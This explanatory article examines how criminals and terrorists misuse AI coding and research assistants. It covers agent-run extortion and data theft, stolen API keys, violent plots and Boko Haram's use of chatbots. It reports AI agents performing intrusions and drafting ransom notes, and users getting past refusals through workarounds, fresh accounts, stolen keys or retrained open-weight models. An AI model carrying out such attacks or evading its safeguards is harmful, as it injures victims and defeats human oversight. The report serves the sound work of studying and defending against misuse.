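# Misuse of AI research and coding assistants by terrorists and cybercriminals

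## AI research assistants and the problem of dual use

An AI research assistant is a language model, often able to run code and use other software, that helps people with scientific or technical work. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. An assistant used for programming is usually called a coding assistant. Scientists, engineers and students use these assistants every day. Some people also use them to steal data, extort money or prepare violence, and concern about this misuse now affects how companies release their models. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern.

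### What an assistant does in late 2026

At its simplest, an assistant answers questions. The leading assistants also work as agents, meaning that the model acts through other software with little supervision. The user sets a goal, and the model chooses a first step, carries it out (for example, by running a program or opening a web page), and uses the result to choose the next step, until it reaches the goal or gives up. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, lists online research, scientific data analysis, and installing and testing software among the jobs that a user can hand over.

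Some of these jobs are now very long. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The model also spent 30 hours formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Yu Yang describes another Anthropic demonstration in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days without a break, and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop.

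Research groups have built agents that search the scientific literature, propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Agents can also operate biological tools, which are AI models trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, expects agents to coordinate several such tools across a whole project, from the scientific reasoning to the automated laboratory (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026). A user who could not run these tools directly can then ask for results in ordinary language. How much this widens access in practice is unclear, because few researchers have studied it.

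METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains the method with two Claude models released less than three months apart. The earlier model succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person about five hours, and the later one did so at tasks that take about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few very long tasks to test on. Both models are now well behind the best. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, progress remains exponential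 where a computer can check the answer and is weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

An AI assistant can run a program, see within seconds whether it works, and try again. Laboratory advice takes longer to test because somebody has to carry out the procedure. Assistants will therefore probably help hackers sooner, and more, than they help people trying to make biological weapons.

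### Dual use

Knowledge or a tool is dual use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A well-known example from medicine is botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances in nature. It causes botulism, a paralysing illness, and several governments studied it as a weapon in the twentieth century. In the 1970s Alan Scott, an eye surgeon in San Francisco, began testing very small doses on patients with crossed eyes, using the same action that makes the toxin poisonous to weaken their overactive eye muscles. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 1989, and doctors now also give it for muscle spasms and migraine.

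Software designed to reduce harm can also be used to cause it. Bengio and colleagues mention an early demonstration in which researchers took a program that helped chemists make molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic. In computer security, the helpful and harmful uses are even closer, because a defender who wants to repair a flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it both have to find it first.

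The company that runs an assistant sees the request but seldom the purpose behind it. Anthropic has written of biological capabilities that "it is often difficult to distinguish" the beneficial uses from the harmful ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, treats this as the central problem in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026). Refusing every doubtful request also does harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, overly strict blocking hampers the people who defend computer systems.

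### What stops most would-be attackers

Most people who want to cause great harm never do, because they lack knowledge, hands-on skill, labour, money or materials, or because they fear being caught. Software lowers some of these barriers far more than others.

An assistant lowers the knowledge barrier more than any other. Much of the relevant information is already public, but it is scattered and hard for an outsider to interpret. An assistant gathers it, explains it and fits it to the user's situation faster than the user could with a search engine. It can also help when something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. The study tested only written answers, and carrying out a procedure still requires practical skill.

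Hands-on skill is harder to pass on than knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, starts from the premise that untrained people in biology often lack skill rather than knowledge. Assistants can convey part of this skill by commenting on photographs, video or speech while the user works, but laboratory trials are needed to measure how much. The barrier is much lower in programming, because the assistant writes and tests the code itself.

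A criminal with a coding agent needs to recruit fewer programmers. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decisions. AI does not yet save comparable labour in physical work, although automated laboratories could change that.

AI assistance costs far less than a specialist's labour. Anthropic charges $40 for a million tokens (word fragments) of Fable 5.2's output, the equivalent of several long books. AI does not lower the price of laboratory equipment or loosen the controls on materials, which are the barrier that software affects least. Suppliers restrict dangerous substances, and some companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, nevertheless warns in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*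 that future systems might help attackers plan around such defences and avoid the police.

Fear of being caught can deter a plotter from seeking help, since anyone he asks may go to the police. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI offers the flexibility of a human adviser with the secrecy of working alone. But a conversation with a company's assistant leaves a record on the company's computers, which staff may review and investigators may obtain, so the plotter may be less safe than he believes. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, so users can work offline and unobserved.

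An attacker has to get past every barrier that applies to his plan. Someone with perfect instructions and no materials has no weapon. A simple risk model shows what follows when some barriers fall and others hold:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm done by a success

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* uses these three parameters to conclude that AI-assisted planning raises the first two, because more people become capable and their plans improve. The third rises less because major barriers to carrying out an attack remain. In a hypothetical example, if an assistant increased attempts by half and doubled the chance of success, expected harm would triple even if no single attack was worse than before.

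### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI assistant than with the other tools available to them. Researchers measure it by giving the same task to two groups, one with an assistant and one that typically has only the internet. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second complete the task, the uplift is ten percentage points. Testing this directly on biological weapons would raise legal and ethical problems, so researchers use harmless tasks that require similar abilities, and they have to argue that the results apply to real weapons. Early studies found little or no effect, and at least one later study found a substantial one. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence mixed and note that results quickly become outdated as the models improve.

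Marginal risk is the risk a tool adds to what search engines, books and other software already allow. It depends on uplift, how many people want to do harm, whether they would use the tool, and what else would stop them. A model might give large uplift on a task that no attacker cares about and so add almost no risk.

Both ideas need a baseline, and companies have not settled on one. The Frontier Model Forum, in a separate issue brief on risk thresholds, notes that some thresholds compare a model with the online resources of a fixed year and others with whatever is available now. The choice can decide the result. If each new model helps an attacker slightly more than the one before, every release looks nearly harmless compared with last year's models, even though the newest may add a great deal compared with a library and a search engine. The Forum also found no agreed meaning for "significant"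 uplift, so two companies could publish the same finding and draw opposite conclusions from it.

Averages also hide the difference between helping beginners and helping experts. A beginner who gains basic competence can attempt something that was previously out of reach, which adds to the number of people who could do harm. An expert could already do the work, but can now get past a particular bottleneck in days instead of months, or try ten designs in the time one used to take. Specialists disagree about which matters more. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey in which national security experts named lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states as AI's chief threat. Specialists who worry more about experts reply that an assistant can help someone who has some training and is missing one piece, whereas a complete novice will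 fail in the lab anyway.

Existing measurements cannot settle how much AI assistants help experts, because the tests tend to use novices. Novices are easy to recruit and have roughly similar knowledge, whereas experts differ so much in what they already know that a fair comparison group is hard to assemble. Companies have had to act without an answer. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific or technical education who tried to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it had no proof that the model would do so.

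### Who the attackers are

How much an AI assistant helps an attacker depends on the skills and resources the attacker already has. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He argues that developers should state what they assume about these attributes before they test a model, since a test with undergraduates reveals little about how much the model would help a government laboratory.

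Lone attackers usually lack most of these things. They have the most to gain in knowledge and planning because they have no colleagues to consult, and an assistant can partly fill that gap. They still have to obtain materials and do the physical work themselves.

Organised terrorist groups have members, funds and sometimes territory, and can divide the work. They also have ways of learning that predate AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and attributes the transfer of know-how so far to human skill rather than AI. The cartels are criminal organisations, but any estimate of the marginal risk from AI should account for armed groups' ability to pick up new techniques without it.

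Profit-seeking criminals want crimes they can repeat, and mass killing is not profitable, so they use AI mainly for fraud, data theft and extortion. Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminal groups use AI in their operations, and they describe underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to buyers with little skill. They leave open whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, since better detection could also explain part of the rise in reported attacks.

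States are included here mainly for comparison. They can hire specialists, buy equipment and wait for years, so an assistant adds more to their speed than to their competence. It is also harder to rule out that they would benefit. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, even after extensive testing, it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

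### The developer's layers of protection

No single safeguard has proved sufficient, so developers stack several. Zhang repeats the usual comparison with slices of Swiss cheese, in which a threat that slips through a hole in one slice may still run into the next. The main layers are these:

- Filtered training data: the developer removes dangerous material, such as data on pathogens, before the model learns from it.
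- Trained refusal: the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests.
- Safety classifiers: smaller AI systems check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous, along with some harmless ones (false positives).
- Account monitoring and bans: the company looks for signs of misuse across a customer's activity and closes the accounts of those it catches.
- Trusted access: vetted users receive capabilities that the company blocks for the public.

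Claude Fable and Claude Mythos illustrate the last of these. Anthropic explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

The effects of filtering training data and training a model to refuse are built into the model itself. Classifiers, monitoring and vetting work only while the company runs the model on its own computers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without them. That person can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses.

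## Data theft and extortion carried out with coding assistants

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into organisations in several countries, copy their files and threaten to publish them unless the victims paid. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) estimates that the operation affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Criminals had asked chatbots for help with code before, but this one also had the agent run programs inside the victims' networks.

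### What the agent did and what the criminal did

To extort an organisation with stolen data, an attacker has to find one with weak defences, get in, reach the computers that hold valuable data, copy the data, work out what it is worth and frighten the victim into paying. Anthropic found that Claude Code was used in all of these steps. The agent scanned thousands of possible entry points, helped carry out the intrusions, wrote malicious programs, and sorted thousands of stolen personal, financial and medical records. It also went through the victims' accounts to estimate how much each could pay, and drafted ransom notes that quoted the victim's own figures.

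The criminal set the goal and gave the software a file of standing instructions about preferred methods. The software made many of the other decisions, including how to enter a network and which files to take. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in its detailed account of the case, but mentions some above $500,000 in its summary. It does not say whether anyone paid.

Anthropic concluded that one operator with an agent can now do as much damage as a criminal team. Its records are good evidence of what the agent did, because the work passed through the company's own computers, but weaker evidence of what the criminal could have managed alone. The standing instructions suggest that the criminal already knew how intrusions work, so the agent probably saved labour more than it supplied missing knowledge.

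### Criminals who depend on the assistant

A ransomware seller in the United Kingdom also appears to have lacked technical knowledge. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. By January 2025, the seller was advertising ready-made packages on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged from the seller's use of Claude that the seller could not write or repair the more difficult parts without it.

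That judgement is an inference, since people also ask for help with things they could do more slowly by themselves. Anthropic also doesn't name any victims of the product. If the inference is right, the effect extends beyond one seller, because the customers need even less skill than the seller does.

Another fraud in the same report gives better evidence that an assistant can make up for missing skill. North Korean workers got remote programming jobs at Western technology companies under false identities, and their wages helped to fund the country's weapons programmes. They asked Claude for help with routine programming, emails to colleagues, and even the meaning of a smiley. Yet they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. This evidence is better because employers with no reason to flatter the workers, rather than the workers themselves, judged the work good enough.

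Skilled criminals use the same assistants to save time. Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well but left most of the programming to Claude. Samples of his malware appeared on a public file-scanning service within two hours of Claude generating the code, which suggests he was already using it against people.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show which uses are common, so Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the user's actions to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American nonprofit MITRE, and recorded 13,873 such actions. The sample was therefore not random and did not include every account that the company banned.

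Of these 832 users, 560 (67.3%) used AI to develop malicious software, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. The extortionist of August 2025, whose agent worked inside the victims' systems, was therefore unusual. Four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code, so having a coding agent did not distinguish the most dangerous users from the rest.

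Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together ratings of how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the user did or could have done. The share of users with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

This rise in scores does not imply that there were more victims. The simple risk model described earlier multiplies its components, so a zero in any of them makes the whole result zero. The researchers added the components instead, so that a user who builds a working weapon but never releases it would still get a score. That makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate first. The researchers describe the scores as measures of concern, not as predictions that an attack will succeed.

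Better detection may also explain part of the increase, as they acknowledge. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a model in each half of a year, and that 300 of them are dangerous. In the first half, the company catches 40% of everyone, which gives 120 dangerous users among 400, or 30%. In the second half, better monitoring catches 80% of the dangerous users but still 40% of the others. That gives 240 dangerous users among 520, or 46%, so the share rises by about half even though the misuse itself has not changed.

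Guru and colleagues nevertheless think some of the change is real, because users asked less often for help building tools and more often for help exploring networks and copying data out automatically. This is plausible, but a company that became better at spotting live intrusions would see the same shift in its sample.

Detected accounts are evidence that a kind of misuse happens, and counting them gives a minimum for how often. At least 560 accounts used Claude to develop malicious software that year. The share of all cybercriminals who use AI can't be calculated from these accounts, because they leave out everyone who used another company's model, ran an open-weight model at home or escaped notice. They also don't measure uplift, because there is no comparison group of criminals who attempted the same crimes without an assistant.

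### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

A year after the first extortion case, agents were carrying out the live part of attacks for several groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in cybercrime and other fields, including biology. Several were run by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing large collections of data and threatening to publish them. The affiliates had their own tools and routines, but Anthropic thinks they belonged to one overall operation.

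In one case, an affiliate went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its business customers. In about 34 hours, the same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can open an account without a password, for more than 40 corporate systems. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

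The number of victims depends as much on how businesses store their data as on AI. When many companies entrust their records to one supplier, a single break-in exposes all of them. In an attack on another software supplier, the thieves reached data from thousands of customer organisations. Anthropic also reports that affiliates got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. One attacker claimed to have used programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws to collect $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also extorted.

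The affiliates also stole access to Claude. A business that builds products on Claude identifies itself to Anthropic with an access key, a secret string that works much like a password. The affiliates found such keys in their victims' systems and used them to run their own attacks. They used one key for about three weeks, in part to break into a French retail chain. When a key is stolen, its owner pays for the attacker's computing, and the attacker's requests appear under the owner's name.

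According to Anthropic, all of these keys came from its customers' systems, not its own. Another criminal, a Russian speaker who had previously extorted hotel booking and financial technology companies, deliberately sought keys. He attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. He said he wanted to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

### Whether attackers still need to be sophisticated

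Anthropic concludes from these cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best example is a French-speaking political activist who worked alone in the spring of 2026. He targeted 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media outlets and think tanks along with their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of them. He took about 140,000 records from one organisation, including data on people's political opinions. He also built a search engine that let anyone look up members of the targeted movement by name. Anthropic believes that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

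Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, with almost no technical guidance. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a weakness. CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents.

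"Sophisticated" can describe an operation's size and coordination or the skill of the people behind it. There is good evidence for Anthropic's claim if the word refers to size. One person can now attack dozens of organisations at once and process more stolen data than they could read.

The evidence on skill is weaker. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical misuse. Many of the attackers were also far from beginners. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group in the report were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had been an intern at a security company. However, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate carelessly left his own server address and passwords exposed, and this did not prevent the thefts.

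People also did some of the hardest parts of the crime themselves. Anthropic notes that they chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. A criminal who breaks into a company with an agent's help still has to persuade the company to pay, receive the money and avoid arrest.

In the study of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues compared each user's technical skill with the rest of that user's risk score and found a weak correlation of 0.28. Skill would therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score. The correlation may be weak because part of the remaining score measures how much the model contributed, and experts may need less help from it. The result is consistent with the idea that skill matters less than it did before coding agents, but there is no equivalent figure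 from those earlier years.

A person with moderate skill can probably now run an operation that used to need a team, but it is less certain that a complete beginner can do so reliably. Press coverage does not help settle this. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026), for example, takes its figures from Anthropic, so it is not independent evidence for them.

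### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, learns of such attacks mainly from the organisations that suffer them. Its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agent software that security professionals had written for authorised tests of their clients' defences. They ran it with cheap open-weight models or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

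Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain. Compared with a person working without such tools, though, the agents were quicker, searched more thoroughly, learned from failure at once and cost little to run. Their activity was easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. It believes that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

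This contradicts Anthropic less than it first appears to, because Anthropic also writes that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. It does describe some previously undocumented flaws, including one that the French-speaking activist exploited in widely used website software and several that the Chinese-speaking group found in a security product. But these flaws were of familiar kinds, and defenders know in general how to look for them.

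Lower costs can let criminals do much more damage without any new technique. Many small organisations have been safe mainly because nobody thought they were worth the trouble of attacking. For example, if breaking into a small charity would bring a criminal $1,000 on average but cost him $3,000 in skilled labour, he would leave it alone. If an AI agent cut the cost to $100, that charity and thousands like it would become worth attacking. Anthropic makes the general argument that AI lowers attackers' costs while leaving the possible gains about the same, which makes previously marginal targets worthwhile.

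On 3 November, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin's earlier article, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in step with the number of flaws companies were finding. Three weeks after Horne's warning, the agency announced the marked rise. Victims' reports have a similar weakness to Anthropic's banned accounts, because organisations will report more AI-assisted attacks as they learn to recognise them.

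The NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that the NCSC wrote it because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. The institute had planted no flaw in the test for them to find. The November post was about what criminals were doing with cheap tools, not what the best models can do in a test. Both posts can be right, particularly while developers restrict access to their most capable models. Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in any of the cyber operations it described in September. But the judgement that attacks are not novel is based on the tools criminals have now, and it could become outdated when they get better ones.

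OpenAI had reached a similar view a year earlier. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in October 2025, it wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain novel offensive capability from its models. It had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and political influence campaigns. According to OpenAI, the users it banned included a hacker and a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that had fitted AI into the way they already worked. The report agrees with the NCSC on novelty but is weaker evidence on autonomy, because most of the agent-run operations that Anthropic described came later.

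### How companies find these users

Account monitoring can catch misuse that safety classifiers miss, because many steps in an intrusion look harmless on their own. For example, a request to list the computers on a network is routine for an administrator, but it is more suspicious if the account has spent the previous week sorting other people's medical records.

Automated systems first select suspicious accounts, which investigators then examine. Anthropic found the Russian-speaking developer through Clio, a tool it uses to analyse patterns across conversations while protecting users' privacy. Staff found the 17-victim extortion campaign less systematically, by searching for threats on their own initiative. They found a suspected Chinese spy the same way, whose campaign against Vietnamese targets had lasted nine months.

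Some leads come from outside the AI companies. Anthropic traced the North Korean workers by starting from public reporting and adding information that other organisations shared privately. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company linked several accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups.

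Companies also use each case to improve their monitoring. After the extortion campaign, Anthropic began building a classifier to detect such activity and gave partners technical details to help them watch for the same attacker. According to Guru and colleagues, after the study of banned accounts it changed its systems to look for the behaviour of the highest-risk users and began blocking some requests immediately on its most capable models, such as requests to develop ransomware. Security professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attack can apply for verification so that they can continue.

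### What a ban achieves

A ban cuts the user off from one company's models, at least under that account, and an early ban can prevent their misuse altogether. In October 2024 a North Korean group that spreads malicious software through fake job interviews opened four accounts with Anthropic. Automated checks banned two of them immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without sending any requests. But the group carried on without Claude, and Anthropic says the wider campaign went on to develop new malicious software and compromise more than 140 victims around the world.

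More often, the company bans the account after some of the harm has been done. The ban does not recover stolen data or imprison anyone, but the company can pass what it learned to the police and warn the victims. Anthropic told authorities, industry partners and victims about the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. A record of everything a criminal asked an assistant to do may be more useful to investigators than the ban itself.

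It is harder to say how quickly banned users return. Anthropic gives no figure in its September 2026 report, and any figure would probably be too low, because a company can count only the returning users it recognises. Some do come back. OpenAI describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that resumed after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models.

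Some attackers treat accounts as disposable. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* reports that Russian-speaking criminals used a temporary account for a single session, made a small improvement to their malicious software and then abandoned the account. Banning such an account afterwards does not hinder them, but companies can respond by making it harder to open a new one. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that when OpenAI acted against a scam operation in the Cambodian city of Poipet in August 2026, it blocked new registrations as well as banning the existing accounts.

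Stolen access keys are a more serious problem for this kind of monitoring, because the attacker does not need an account. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on other people's keys. If the company blocks a stolen key, it also cuts off an innocent customer, and the thief may have others. Anthropic describes criminal resellers who replace each key as it runs out. Some of them also cheat their customers. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed the requests to a different model, and stole its buyers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

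A banned user can also go to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so one company often sees only part of what they are doing. Companies can see more by sharing information, but this doesn't help against attackers who run open-weight models themselves. Loui told Johnson that older open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, already work well enough for many of the groups that CrowdStrike tracks.

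## Violent plots in which a chatbot was consulted

In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that the suspect had used AI in the planning. The case opens *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, a paper published on 28 October by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. The paper, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, analyses twelve violent plots assisted by chatbots and compares them with experts' forecasts of how terrorists might misuse AI.

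The article analyses twelve plots in Europe and North America in which someone used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other material) to prepare an attack. It leaves out propaganda, although many militants and sympathisers already use AI to make it. The article also mentions "at least eleven" plots since the beginning of 2025. "At least" allows for a twelfth, which may also be older or may not count as terrorist or extremist.

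Either number is small. Cook (2026) writes in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* that ten EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, about half of them unsuccessful. Six people died, and police in the EU arrested 486 suspects. This count of attacks and the ICCT's count of plots use different definitions, but even if all twelve ICCT plots were among the 45 attacks, they would make up only about a quarter.

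The real number of plots involving chatbots is probably higher than twelve, because security agencies often do not release details of how suspects used AI, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more plotters will have used one too, just as nearly all plotters have used a search engine. The count will therefore rise regardless of how useful chatbots are to terrorists. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects more attacks that involve AI in some way, but not necessarily more attacks because of AI.

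### What plotters ask for

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) draws on a separate database of plots and attacks in 2025 and describes three uses of AI. Plotters used AI tools to learn about subjects ranging from avoiding detection to technical details of weapons. They generated pictures of the attacks they envisioned. They also discussed their plans with a chatbot, which adapted its advice to what they told it.

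A chatbot can converse with a would-be attacker much as a human accomplice can, which a search engine cannot do. Dass compares chatbots with the "virtual planners" of earlier years, members of armed groups who coached would-be attackers abroad over social media from conflict zones. He does not think that chatbots have replaced these people, but some lone attackers now turn to ChatGPT for similar support. A chatbot lacks the practical experience that a virtual planner may have, but anyone can reach it at any hour.

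Some plotters seem to want approval as much as information. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that suspects' chat logs include requests for ideological validation and for justifications of an attack. In a British case that predates ChatGPT, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He and a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A court later convicted him of treason.

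### Las Vegas and Pirkkala

On 1 January 2025 a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. A week later, officials said the suspected driver had used ChatGPT to plan the blast, according to Reuters' *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025). He had asked it technical questions about explosives. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that he asked how to evade the police.

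The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, could very probably have built the device without ChatGPT, which seems at most to have saved him some time. He was a serving soldier in the US Army's Special Forces, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him only information already public on the internet, along with warnings. The officials' statement is good evidence that he asked the questions, but it does not show that the answers changed what he built. The explosion slightly injured several bystanders, and he was the only person who died.

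In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, in southern Finland. DW reports that he wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, and Security Management reports that he spent months using a chatbot to refine the manifesto and his plan. According to an EU document cited by Cook, the boy wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting" and gave no political motive.

This boy could also have acted without AI, because a pupil needs no technical help to attack classmates with a knife at his own school. It is harder to say whether he would have. The public accounts do not show whether months of work on a manifesto strengthened his intention, or whether he had already formed it and used the chatbot only as a writing aid.

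### What former Boko Haram members said

The fullest account of an armed group's use of chatbots comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria (HSToday, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*). Boko Haram is a jihadist movement with two rival factions, one of which belongs to the Islamic State network. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, but Juelich's own *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates them to the summer of 2025 and early 2026.

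The former members said that both factions used chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described asking for help with explosives and faulty weapons, and with identifying captured equipment, planning attacks and reviewing what had gone wrong. One of them told Juelich, in a passage quoted by ADF Magazine, "It is like a human robot!"

Both factions also set up special units that managed AI accounts and paid for subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or the unit, which sent back an answer. Foreign jihadists came to train selected commanders, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters reportedly attended one session. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users looked for a workaround, asked the foreign trainers for help or moved to another account.

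If a company bans a lone attacker, like those in Las Vegas and Pirkkala, it may end that person's access for a while. But a group with accounts on several platforms can keep using chatbots after losing one, and it can teach new members what the old ones learned.

Juelich had advantages few researchers have. In *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she explains that people are generally reluctant to discuss the subject, and that she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade. Former members can describe training sessions and chains of command that leave little trace online. Members of two warring factions gave similar accounts, which makes it less likely that one group invented the story.

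The former fighters' testimony is better evidence that the groups used AI than that AI made them more dangerous. The interviewees may misremember, exaggerate or play down their own part. Most fighters had no access to the chatbots, so some of what the interviewees know about the answers may be second-hand. One credited AI with making the group's bombs more powerful, but foreign trainers were visiting during the same years, and bomb-makers also improve with practice. Another said that the group had once lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent on an operation, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough, though a commander might draw that lesson from the losses alone.

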